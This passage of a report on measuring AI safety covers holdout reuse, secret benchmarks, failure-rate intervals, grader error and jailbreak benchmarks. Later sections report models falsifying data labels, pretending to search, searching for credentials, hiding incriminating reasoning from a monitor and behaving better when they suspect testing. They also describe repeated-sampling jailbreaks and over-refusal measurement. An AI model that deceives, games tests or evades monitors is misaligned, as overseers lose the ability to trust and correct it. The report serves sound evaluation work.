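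Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives competitors less feedback. The organizer scores each submission privately and releases the score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the competitor sees the old best score again, and so can't learn from small fluctuations. With k submissions and n test items, the error is then at most on the order of (log(k)/n)^(1/3), however the competitor uses the feedback. No method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log(k)/n). Extra submissions raise the Ladder's error bound only slightly, but halving it takes about eight times as many items. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds. If ten teams at a company each get separate feedback from one sealed set and share what they learn, the set could need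 ten times as many items.

The Ladder suits competitions better than safety claims because it tracks only the best model so far. A new version that is much less safe than the last one gets the same reply as a version that is equally safe. A company could use it to screen candidates, but would still need an ordinary score for the model it releases.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) propose a different method, Thresholdout, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. In the vendor's case, it would compare the assistant's failure rates on the tuning items and the sealed items. If the two rates roughly agree, the engineer sees only the tuning rate and learns nothing else about the sealed items. If they disagree, the engineer sees the sealed rate with random noise added, which uses up one of a fixed number of corrections. Once these run out, the method returns no more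 results.

Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples with random labels, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They used the holdout to help choose 500 variables, then used it again to test the resulting classifier, which appeared to be more than 63% accurate. When they accessed the holdout through Thresholdout instead, the overfitting essentially disappeared.

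The number of sealed items that Thresholdout needs is on the order of

(ln(m/β)/τ²) × min{B, √(B × ln(ln(m/β)/τ))},

where m is the number of questions, B the budget of corrections, τ the tolerated error and β the chance of exceeding it. The number of questions enters only through a logarithm, so an analyst can ask a great many as long as few of them use up the budget.

These guarantees are far too loose to determine how large a safety test should be. For 100 questions, one correction, an error of one percentage point and 95% confidence, the constants in the proof require about 138 million items. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in their proof aren't meant for direct use, and they used less cautious ones in their experiment. Even the simpler bound's margin of 6.4 points is too wide to measure a failure rate of 1%, and it is much larger than the 0.7-point error in the example of the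 100 models.

The theory is more useful for showing that a holdout becomes less reliable as the answers drawn from it reveal more. Suppose the person holding the sealed items replies only "pass" or "fail", and stops after two fails. Twenty replies can then form only 211 different sequences: 1 with no fails, 20 with one and 190 with two. The risk of a misleading result on the next question is therefore at most 211 times the risk for a single test planned in advance. If any mix of passes and fails were possible, the multiplier would be about a million.

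Ordinary use may do much less harm than a deliberate attack. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams in a real Kaggle competition and found little overfitting. Chance could explain the differences between the public and final scores. They suggest that analysts who only check whether a new model clearly beats their old one are in effect already following the Ladder. This finding is somewhat reassuring for a developer that checks its private set occasionally, but not for one that reads every failure and trains on it.

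### Does secrecy discourage gaming?

The usual argument for secrecy is that developers can't train for a test they haven't seen. Economists and computer scientists also argue that uncertainty about how an evaluator will judge can make gaming the evaluation not worth the effort.

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, study an evaluator who accepts or rejects candidates based on a score that the candidates can pay to raise. In one example, scores run from 1 to 100, candidates at 50 or above are qualified, and each extra point costs a third of what acceptance is worth. A pass mark of 52 keeps out everyone unqualified, because even a candidate at 49 would need three points, which cost as much as acceptance is worth. But qualified candidates at 50 and 51 must waste money on reaching 52. If the chance of acceptance instead rose by a third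 with each point, nobody would gain by paying. Braverman and Garg prove that, under mild conditions on costs, this is always true of the most efficient rule. Truong and colleagues compare such a rule to a hidden test set that keeps changing, because a developer can't be sure what score a given model will get.

The result depends on assumptions that may not hold for AI safety. It assumes that raising the score leaves true quality unchanged, but a developer that trains against likely attacks may make its model safer. It also assumes that the evaluator keeps its promise to randomize. Once nobody is gaming, the evaluator can make more accurate decisions by going back to a fixed pass mark, and candidates who expect that will start gaming again. Braverman and Garg don't recommend secrecy itself, which they call impractical because information leaks over time.

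Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, consider an employer who hires a worker for two tasks without knowing which one the worker finds easier. If the pay formula is public and simple, the worker can concentrate on the easier task. If the employer announces two possible formulas, each favoring a different task, and picks one at random, a cautious worker puts effort into both. A safety evaluator could similarly announce that a test covers, for example, preventing fraud and preventing privacy leaks, but conceal which will count more. This supports publishing a test's design and hiding only some details of the scoring.

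In this model, secrecy exposes the worker to more risk, so the worker wants higher pay. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent formula does better than secrecy if the worker has no private knowledge about the tasks, if the worker isn't cautious enough to work on both, or if the employer doesn't value balance enough. The second condition could easily apply to a large AI company that can absorb one bad score.

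Hiding a rule can also make the evaluator's decisions less accurate. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the increase in error the "price of opacity" and identify conditions under which the evaluator should publish the rule. People who can't see a rule still guess at it, and an evaluator who doesn't know their guesses can't allow for how they will respond. Some people also guess better than others. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes earlier work in which groups that see different samples of past scores end up with unfair results. In AI testing, a developer that has submitted dozens of models to a private benchmark presumably knows more about it than a newcomer.

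These models provide reasonable support for hiding test items, but none was built to describe AI evaluation, and their conclusions depend on their assumptions. Preventing direct training on the items is still the stronger reason to keep them secret.

### A simulated market

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, tried to model AI evaluation more directly. They simulated 40 months of a market with six AI companies, 51 groups of customers, investors, a regulator, the media and an evaluator with 13 benchmarks. Each company's models had six abilities, such as reasoning, knowledge and safety. They studied the gap between a model's published score on a benchmark and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs were closest to what that benchmark measured.

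When language models made the companies' decisions, switching from public to private benchmarks narrowed the gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks. It widened the gap on the other three (instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning) in all ten runs. When fixed rules made the decisions, the switch narrowed the gap on nine.

The gap widened because the private items rewarded a slightly different mix of abilities than the public ones. The clinical benchmark mainly tested knowledge, but its private version gave more credit for reasoning. Companies had invested heavily in reasoning because the benchmarks as a whole rewarded it, so their clinical scores rose while their customers were no better off. When the researchers made the items private without changing the mix, each benchmark's gap widened in 40–70% of runs, with no consistent pattern.

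Dave and colleagues chose the mix of abilities in the simulated benchmarks and present the results as hypotheses to test, so the results aren't evidence about how often real private benchmarks mislead people. When they added a benchmark of expert knowledge at the start, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the rule-based runs. The simulation also treats contamination as part of the difference between the public and private mixes, so it can't show how much secrecy helps against contamination alone.

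The mechanism is plausible, though, and a safety test could have the same problem. If the vendor's staff find crude scam requests easiest to write, a private fraud test may end up with too many of them, and an assistant could score well by refusing obvious requests. The vendor can check for this by asking someone who didn't write the items to sort them into categories, then comparing the result with the mix in the design document.

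### Faulty items, small sets and broken trends

Outsiders can find and report mistakes in a public benchmark but not in a private one. Truong and colleagues note that researchers can't analyze errors on individual SEAL items. When failures are rare, a few mistakes can greatly change the measured failure rate. If two of the vendor's six failures were harmless answers that the grader misread, the rate would fall from 0.3% to 0.2%. The vendor could pay outside reviewers to check the items in confidence, and could publish items once it retires them.

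Private sets also tend to be small because the vendor has to pay for every item. When the vendor trusts only a few people to write the items, those people are likely to think of a narrower range of attacks.

A test set can become stale even if it stays secret. Truong and colleagues recommend rotating hidden datasets, generating new items and limiting how often any model is exposed to them. The vendor should retire an item once engineers have read the assistant's answer to it, the same trick has appeared in public, or the item has gone through an outside API too many times. But replacing items makes it harder to compare results over time. If the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 0.6% after the vendor replaces its set, the assistant may have become less safe, or the new items may be harder.

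The vendor can distinguish between these explanations by running the old version of the assistant on the new items, if that version is still available. If each set had its own version number, readers would at least know not to treat the two results as a trend. Replacing only a quarter of the items at a time would leave 1,500 items common to both sets, but at a failure rate of 0.3% the assistant would fail only four or five of them, too few to detect anything but a large change.

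## Calculating a failure rate and its uncertainty

The example vendor found 0 unsafe responses in 1,000 public items and 6 in 2,000 private ones. It has to define a failure and work out how far each measured rate could be from the true one before it can tell a client what these results mean.

### What counts as a failure

Suppose an assistant gives ten replies in each of 100 conversations, and five of those conversations contain one unsafe reply each. It fails in 5% of conversations but only 0.5% of replies. OpenAI grades only the last reply in its standard safety tests, but in its simulated conversations about mental health it grades every reply and reports the share that were safe. A vendor also has to decide how to count runs that crash before the assistant answers. Counting them as safe lowers the failure rate without adding any evidence. Vendors may make these choices differently, which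 makes their failure rates harder to compare.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton, recommends reporting the worst outcomes and the spread of severity alongside the average, to show how serious the failures were. The researchers read transcripts from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, which the final scores did not show. The example vendor should likewise tell the client how many of its six failures cost a customer money.

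### Refusals of harmless requests

To measure over-refusal, the vendor needs a second test set of harmless requests. The most useful ones look suspicious. For example, a customer who wants to protect their card might ask how criminals steal card numbers. If the assistant refuses 40 of 1,000 such requests, its over-refusal rate is 4%. If a new version gives only 2 unsafe responses on the private set but refuses 90 of the harmless requests, the vendor has probably made the assistant more cautious but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

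OpenAI plots the two measures against each other and reports that GPT-6 Astra did better on both than earlier models. It also checks for answers that help but add needless or judgmental warnings, which a count of refusals would not include. Both tests should use the same version of the assistant with the same filters, because a filter that blocks more attacks often blocks more ordinary customers too. Averaging the two rates would be a mistake, because a wrongly refused question and a leaked address do very different amounts of harm.

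### What zero failures can rule out

If the assistant's true failure rate is p and the items are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n items is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n.

For 1,000 items, the bound is about 0.30%. The public result therefore rules out a 1% failure rate fairly convincingly but is compatible with three failures per thousand. The bound is one-sided, which means that if many vendors calculated one this way, the true rate would exceed the bound in at most about 5% of cases.

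The same formula gives the number of items a claim requires. The vendor would need about 3,000 items with no failures to support "below 0.1%", and about 30,000 to support "below 0.01%". A single failure in the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

The 3/n rule assumes that the tester would notice even one failure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of about 700,000 samples of ChatGPT use for new kinds of misbehavior by GPT-5.4. It makes the weaker assumption that the search would find any kind that appeared at least ten times, and it allows for up to ten different kinds. The search found none, which ruled out rates above about 0.0029%, nearly seven times the 0.0004% that the 3/n rule would give.

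### An interval for six failures

Six failures in 2,000 items is a rate of 0.30%. The usual textbook interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

which gives 0.06% to 0.54%. It works badly when failures are rare. For the public result it would run from 0% to 0%, as if 1,000 items had proved the assistant perfect. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) argues against such intervals for small tests (the CLT, or central limit theorem, is the result that justifies them). With rare failures, the same problem can arise in a test with thousands of items, because the accuracy of the approximation depends on the number of failures as well as the number of items.

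The Wilson interval is a better choice. It includes every true rate for which the observed result would lie within 1.96 standard errors:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For the private result, the interval runs from about 0.14% to 0.65%, or about 14 to 65 unsafe responses in 10,000 conversations like the test items. The interval accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that the vendor chose this version of the assistant because it scored well on the same items.

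### Do the two results differ?

The engineer suspects that contamination explains the gap between 0% and 0.30%, but chance could also explain it. The private set holds 2,000 of the 3,000 items, so if the assistant had the same underlying failure rate on both sets, each failure would have a two-in-three chance of being in the private set. The chance that all six failures would be in the private set is (2/3)⁶, or about 9%. A two-sided test, which also counts splits in the other direction that are at least as unlikely, gives about 19%.

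The 0.30% failure rate is an estimate based on six failures, so the true rate could be lower. At 0.20%, the rate for both sets combined, an assistant would have about a 14% chance of getting through the 1,000 public items without a failure. The engineer might object that the chance is only 5%, but that figure assumes the true rate is 0.30%.

The rates may still differ. Combining the two Wilson intervals gives a range for the private rate minus the public rate of about −0.12 to +0.65 percentage points. If the public set had also contained 2,000 items and produced no failures, the vendor would have had much better evidence of a real difference, because the chance of all six failures falling in the private set would have been (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%, if the rates were equal.

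### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

So far these calculations assume that the grader is always right. A grader's sensitivity is the share of unsafe responses it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe responses it passes. The standard correction, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator, is

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

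Suppose the vendor's grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. The corrected private rate is then (0.003 − 0.001)/0.799, or about 0.25%. In a set of 2,000 mostly safe responses, the grader would produce about two false positives, so about four of the six flagged responses would be real failures. At 80% sensitivity, four detected failures imply about five in total.

If the specificity were 99.7%, the grader would raise about six false alarms, which could account for the vendor's entire failure rate, and the corrected rate would be zero. A difference of 0.2 percentage points in specificity would hardly matter on a test the assistant failed half the time, but here it determines whether there is any evidence of failure.

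The vendor can estimate both figures by comparing the grader's decisions with human labels, but those estimates are uncertain too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that allows for this. Suppose people label 1,000 safe responses, of which the grader wrongly flags one, and 100 unsafe responses, of which it catches 80. The interval is then roughly 0% to 0.74% around the corrected rate of 0.25%. About half of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false alarm rate, and almost none comes from uncertainty in the sensitivity. Lee and colleagues recommend labeling a small pilot sample before choosing how many more responses of each kind to label. In this case, nearly all the extra labels should go to safe responses.

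*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because the denominator approaches zero. The correction also assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rate on the test as on the human-labeled responses, which may not be true if the test contains subtler failures.

With only six flags, the vendor would do better to have people read them all. That removes the false alarms, so the only grader errors left to correct for are the failures it missed. If all six flags were genuine and the sensitivity were 80%, the estimated rate would be 7.5 in 2,000, or about 0.38%. Reading a few hundred of the responses the grader passed would probably not find the one or two missed failures, so the vendor should measure sensitivity by giving the grader responses already known to be unsafe.

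The grader's sensitivity also affects the upper bound on the failure rate when it finds no failures on the public benchmark. If the grader catches 80% of failures, the bound rises from 0.30% to about 0.37%, and if it catches 20%, the bound rises to about 1.5%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a language model checking transaction agents in real use recognized only about a fifth of the failure patterns. It concludes that a rate of zero from such a grader can't bound the true rate without independent human data.

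The vendor should report both the raw rate and the corrected one. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within authorized limits, uses a grader that flags too many violations. The paper's main results are the violations that software could verify and the uncorrected estimate. It uses the corrected figure to show how much grading mistakes might matter. This is sensible when the correction depends on few human labels.

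### Correcting for related items

The intervals above treat the 2,000 private items as independent. Suppose that the vendor's staff actually wrote 200 templates and made ten variants of each, by changing the names, amounts and wording. If the assistant falls for one variant, it is more likely to fall for the others, so the set contains less information than its size suggests. For m variants per template and a correlation ρ between their results, the effective sample size is

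n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

With a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 2,000/3.7, or about 540. The Wilson interval around 0.30% widens to about 0.07% to 1.2%. If the public set had the same structure, its 1,000 items would be equivalent to about 270 independent items, and the upper bound on its failure rate would rise from 0.30% to 1.1%.

A correlation of 0.3 is a plausible assumption. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports standard errors for Anthropic models on MGSM, a mathematics test that asks each of 250 questions in ten languages. Allowing for the repeated questions made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. Allowing for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but raised it by only a tenth on RACE-H, another reading test.

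The vendor can't estimate the correlation reliably from six failures, but it can check which templates produced them. Failures from six different templates would suggest scattered weaknesses, while six from the same template would suggest a single weakness and a result closer to one failure in 200 than to six in 2,000. In either case, the vendor should report the number of templates as well as the number of items.

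Repeated runs of the same item are also related, so running each of the 2,000 items five times doesn't produce 10,000 independent results. Miller recommends averaging the runs for each item, then calculating the standard error across items. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, notes that the evaluation literature has largely reported scores without error bars.

An evaluation can have both grading mistakes and related items. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles both when estimating how often reviews of 82 scientific papers raised similar points. It draws papers at random 10,000 times, keeping all the comparisons from each paper together. Each time, it also redraws the grader's sensitivity and specificity and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. The vendor could do the same with whole templates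 in place of papers, though with so few failures the interval would still be rough.

### A fixed benchmark or a wider population

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls accuracy on a fixed benchmark "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider population of similar items "generalized accuracy". These terms describe right and wrong answers, but the distinction applies equally to the vendor's safe and unsafe ones.

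The failure rate on a fixed set of items and the failure rate on the wider population of items need different intervals. Suppose the vendor runs the private set five times and the same six items fail each time. The failure rate on those 2,000 items is then almost exactly 0.30%, because the only uncertainty comes from variation in the assistant's answers between runs. The rate for the wider population is still uncertain, because a different 2,000 items might have produced two failures or twelve. The Wilson interval applies to the wider population's rate. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, points out that two models can differ significantly on a fixed benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population.

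Apollo Research, an outside tester, tested GPT-6 Astra on a simulated research task. According to OpenAI, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, but in none of 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. If the runs were independent, zero failures in 20,000 would put the failure rate with that prompt below about 0.015%. However many times Apollo repeated this task, the results would be much weaker evidence of how often Astra falsifies data in other tasks.

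Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models to estimate generalized accuracy more precisely. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the language model's ability minus the question's difficulty. The method estimates an ability for each language model and treats the questions' difficulties as draws from a common distribution. Results from many language models therefore help show which questions are hard.

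In a test on 22 leading models and three public benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite), this approach gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averaging, but with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, such as how difficulty varies between questions. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions.

The method can also separate variation between questions from variation between runs. In BIG-Bench Hard, the models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. Their answers to each table problem were more consistent across runs, but their performance varied more between problems. In a safety test, if the same six items always fail, the vendor's engineers can look for what those items have in common, but if different items fail on each run, there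 may be no small group of requests to fix.

Mixed models would add little to the vendor's current result, because six failures from one assistant provide almost no information about the relative difficulty of the other 1,994 items. Mixed models would be more useful to a third-party evaluator that runs the same private set on twenty assistants.

### Hard prompts and ordinary use

Neither kind of accuracy gives a failure rate for ordinary use if the test items were chosen to be hard. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's results on OpenAI's challenging prompts with its later behavior in ChatGPT to see how large the gap can be.

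| Type of unsafe response | Rate on challenging prompts | Rate per 100,000 responses in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

The harassment rate was about 330 times as high on the challenging prompts as in ordinary use, and the violence rate was more than 1,200 times as high, so no single conversion factor would work for both. Sexual content was less common than violence on the challenging prompts but eight times as common in ordinary use. The rate of zero for non-violent wrongdoing didn't mean that users never encountered it.

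Hard prompts are still useful because they produce enough failures to study. At a rate of 11.4 per 100,000, a tester would need about 26,000 ordinary responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of non-violent wrongdoing.

Williams and colleagues estimated rates in ordinary use before release by taking past ChatGPT conversations, removing identifying details, and having the new model write the next reply. Their paper, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the median estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst estimate for GPT-5.4 was wrong by a factor of about 20. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser to do arithmetic while pretending to search, and the actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000.

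The simulation was better than the challenging prompts at predicting whether a type of unsafe response would become more or less common. In the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12, compared with 7 for the challenging prompts. But for GPT-5.4, its estimates were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

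### A real private result

OpenAI used a similar simulation to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model produced a new final turn for 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. Another language model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor then rated any misbehavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

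OpenAI's system card lists 34 flags at level 3 or above for Astra (0.063%) and 73 for Sol (0.135%). The 95% Wilson intervals are about 0.045% to 0.088% for Astra and 0.107% to 0.169% for Sol. Astra's count is 53% lower (95% interval about 30% to 69%). If each flag were equally likely to come from either model, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be well under 1 in 1,000. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the result as "roughly half as many flags", which is accurate, but readers can't calculate the interval from that description.

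This calculation treats the two sets of flags as independent, although both models worked on the same tasks. If the monitor flagged both models on some of those tasks, a paired comparison would give stronger evidence of a difference, because it would count only the tasks where the models' results differ. But tasks from the same employee or codebase may produce similar failures. If this halved the effective sample size, the interval for the reduction would widen to about 17% to 74%, which still excludes zero.

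Grading mistakes are a more serious concern. False alarms that affected both models equally would make the improvement look smaller than it was. If 20 flags for each model were mistaken, the real counts would be 14 for Astra and 53 for Sol. Missed failures could make the improvement look larger than it was. If the monitor caught Astra's serious misbehavior only 47% as often as it caught Sol's, the two models would have the same true rate. This is a real possibility, because the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information there. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a LessWrong commentary, calls it scary when a model misbehaves less often but hides it better.

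Astra may also have behaved better because it suspected it was being tested. Its reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model expressed this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Expressed suspicion is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but this comparison can't rule out suspicion that the models didn't write down.

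The total also doesn't show that flags for deception and for moving data out without permission became less common, while flags for searching for credentials became more common. OpenAI cautions that the results apply mainly to its own employees' use of Codex, because outside customers may give the agent different work.

Neither model received a level 4 flag, which would mean the monitor judged an action to be part of a broader misaligned plan. With 54,218 tasks, the zero-failure bound is about 0.0055%, or 1 in 18,000. That bound assumes the monitor would recognize such a plan. According to OpenAI, level 4 has appeared only as a false alarm or in artificial tests of the monitor, so nobody has measured how well the monitor detects real misaligned plans.

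## Comparing one vendor's safety with another's

OpenAI could compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol because both models did the same coding tasks and the same monitor rated their behavior. A customer choosing between two vendors rarely has results like that. Suppose a competitor of the example vendor reports 2 unsafe responses on its own private set of 2,000 items, a rate of 0.1% against the example vendor's 0.3%. Chance could explain the gap even if both assistants had been tested on the same items, since eight failures between two equally safe assistants would split at least as unevenly as six and two about 29% of the time. But the assistants were tested on different items, and adding more items to each set wouldn't make the rates comparable.

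### Why two private rates don't make a ranking

Suppose both assistants give unsafe responses to 1% of disguised fraud requests and 0.05% of blunt ones. If disguised requests make up 26% of the example vendor's set and 5% of the competitor's, the measured rates will be about 0.3% for the example vendor and 0.1% for the competitor. The example vendor's assistant will look three times as unsafe, even though the two are equally safe, because its test set is harder.

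The vendors may also disagree about what counts as unsafe. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report that they sometimes could not reproduce the success rates in published jailbreak papers, partly because the papers define success differently. In some papers, an attack succeeds if the model doesn't explicitly refuse. Others require a real attempt at an answer, or an answer that achieves the harmful goal. An assistant that responds to a request for a scam email with generalities would fail a safety test under the loosest definition and pass under the strictest.

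Using the same grader for both assistants can still produce a false difference, because the grader's sensitivity and specificity can vary with the system that wrote the responses. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two systems that each respond unsafely half the time and a grader that is 80% accurate on both. If the grader catches 76% of the first system's unsafe responses and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, it reports an unsafe rate of 46% (half of 76% plus half of 16%). If it catches 90% of the second system's unsafe responses and wrongly flags 30% of its safe ones, it reports 60%. The paper also cites a real case from earlier work, in which two graders often marked a distinctive safe behavior of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made this mistake with other models.

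Vendors choose their own test harness and whether to test with the product's filters on. One vendor may let its testers try each attack once, while another lets them keep trying until something works.

### How the number of attempts can reverse a ranking

Testers often report an attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that this usually measures the share of goals the attacker achieves, rather than the share of attacks that succeed. A goal is a harmful request, such as one for instructions on building a phishing website, and the tester may count it as achieved if any one of many attempts works. If each attempt has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, so testers can raise the rate by making more attempts at each goal.

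More attempts can also change which system looks safer. For example, two assistants might be tested on the same 100 harmful requests. Assistant A always complies with five and never complies with the other 95. Assistant B has a 2% chance of complying on each attempt, whatever the request.

| Attempts per request | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% |
| 2 | 5% | 4% |
| 3 | 5% | 6% |
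| 10 | 5% | 18% |
| 50 | 5% | 64% |

B looks safer with one or two attempts, and A looks safer from the third attempt on. Both rankings are correct, so a company should prefer B if it is worried about customers who ask once, and probably A if it is worried about determined criminals. The ranking reverses because A's failures are concentrated in a few requests. If each system were equally likely to fail on every request, the system with the lower failure rate on one attempt would also have the lower rate on fifty.

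The problem is worse when the things being compared get different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues reexamined a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2, an older open model, in which one attack scored 89% and the other 31%. The original researchers had generated 392 responses per request for the first attack and counted a success if the most promising one was harmful, but they generated only one response per request for the second. A request with a 1% chance of working on each try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the two figures can't show which attack is better.

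Repetition alone can be a strong attack. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the smallest Llama 2 chat model 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak at all, and sampled 50 responses to each at a high randomness setting, at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model with a similar number of tries. (The two studies used different graders, so this comparison is itself only rough.)

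Some of those 160 requests, such as questions about how to use adult dating apps, were hardly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests in the political activities category, be borderline for seven and be clearly allowed for two. A system that answered the harmless requests would get a worse safety score than one that refused them.

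Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that a comparison of attack success rates is sound if it meets two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, meaning that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. They liken a violation to a medical trial that compares survival after two years on a new drug with survival after three years on the old one. The second is measurement validity, meaning that the requests and the grader measure those quantities. To check either condition, a reader needs to know what counts as success, which population of requests the items represent, and what the attacker may do. If two vendors keep all of this private, a reader can't check either condition. The argument doesn't apply to testing whose only purpose is to find failures, because a single harmful response proves that a weakness exists, however many attempts it took.

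### What a shared public benchmark fixes

Vendors often don't report results on the same public benchmark, though doing so would make their safety easier to compare. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) found 231 benchmarks named in the announcements of 139 models that 11 companies and research groups released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% (about 146) were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. A few, such as the science test GPQA Diamond, were widely used. Developers also sometimes described the same benchmark as a test of different abilities.

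These figures cover release announcements, which mostly advertise what a model can do. Baack and colleagues left out model cards, where developers put much of their safety testing, so the overlap between safety tests could be higher or lower. The incentive is probably similar for safety tests, though, because a developer that chooses which results to highlight has little reason to pick a test on which a rival does better.

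When two vendors use the same public benchmark, their assistants face the same items, and a customer can read those items to see whether they resemble its own users' requests. If the benchmark has a fixed grader and a precise rule for counting attempts, the definition of failure will match too. The customer can also rerun the benchmark on both products itself.

Scores still depend heavily on how each vendor ran the test. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* lists the prompt that introduces each question among the choices that can change a score. The number of tasks can also differ. OpenAI reported results on 477 of the 500 tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while Anthropic's more recent models attempted all 500. A model that solved 400 of the 477 and none of the other 23 would score 84% on the smaller set and 80% on the full one. A vendor may also publish only the best of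 several versions it tried, as companies have done on Chatbot Arena.

Contamination is harder to fix because it can affect one vendor more than another. If the competitor tuned its assistant on a public safety benchmark and the example vendor didn't, a comparison under identical settings would look fair but would mainly measure which assistant had been tuned on the test items. This is the main reason to test all vendors on the same items and keep those items private.

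### Hidden tests with the same rules for everyone

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, runs a safety test called AILuminate. It has more than 24,000 prompts in each supported language, covering 12 kinds of hazard such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy violations. According to Maple and colleagues, MLCommons publishes about 12,000 as a practice set and keeps the official test set private. Each item is one prompt and one response, and a group of language models grades the responses. Vendors can use the practice set to find problems before the official test, but a vendor that trains on it may also gain an advantage on the hidden prompts.

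The consortium's Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 measures how much a system's safety deteriorates under attack. Its builders chose 264 prompts, 24 for each of 11 hazards, and sent each prompt to every system, first as written and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. They implemented 12 attacks but counted only 11, because the grader couldn't handle the responses to the other one. The "resilience gap" is the share of safe responses without an attack minus the share with one.

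The first run covered eight models that anyone can download, chosen mainly by recent downloads, with at most one per vendor in each of two size classes. The unsafe rate rose from 11.08% on the plain prompts to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. Three large models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. They may have recognized the jailbreaks or failed to understand the scrambled prompts, or the grader may have failed to understand their answers. An earlier version of the benchmark found an average gap of 19.8 points, but the systems, prompts, attacks and grader all changed between versions, so the lower figure doesn't show that models have become safer.

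Each system receives one of five grades. "Excellent" requires an unsafe rate of 0.1% or less. The others depend on a reference system, which is the second-best of the smaller models on the plain prompts:

| Grade | Unsafe rate compared with the reference system |
|---|---|
| Very Good | Up to half |
| Good | More than half, less than 1.5 times |
| Fair | From 1.5 times, less than 3 times |
| Poor | 3 times or more |

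A relative grade helps a buyer compare systems but can't show that any of them is safe. If the reference system responded unsafely to 30% of attacks, a system at 40% would still be graded "Good". To earn the top grade on the plain prompts, a system must fail none of the 264, but zero failures is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.1%, more than ten times the grade's threshold.

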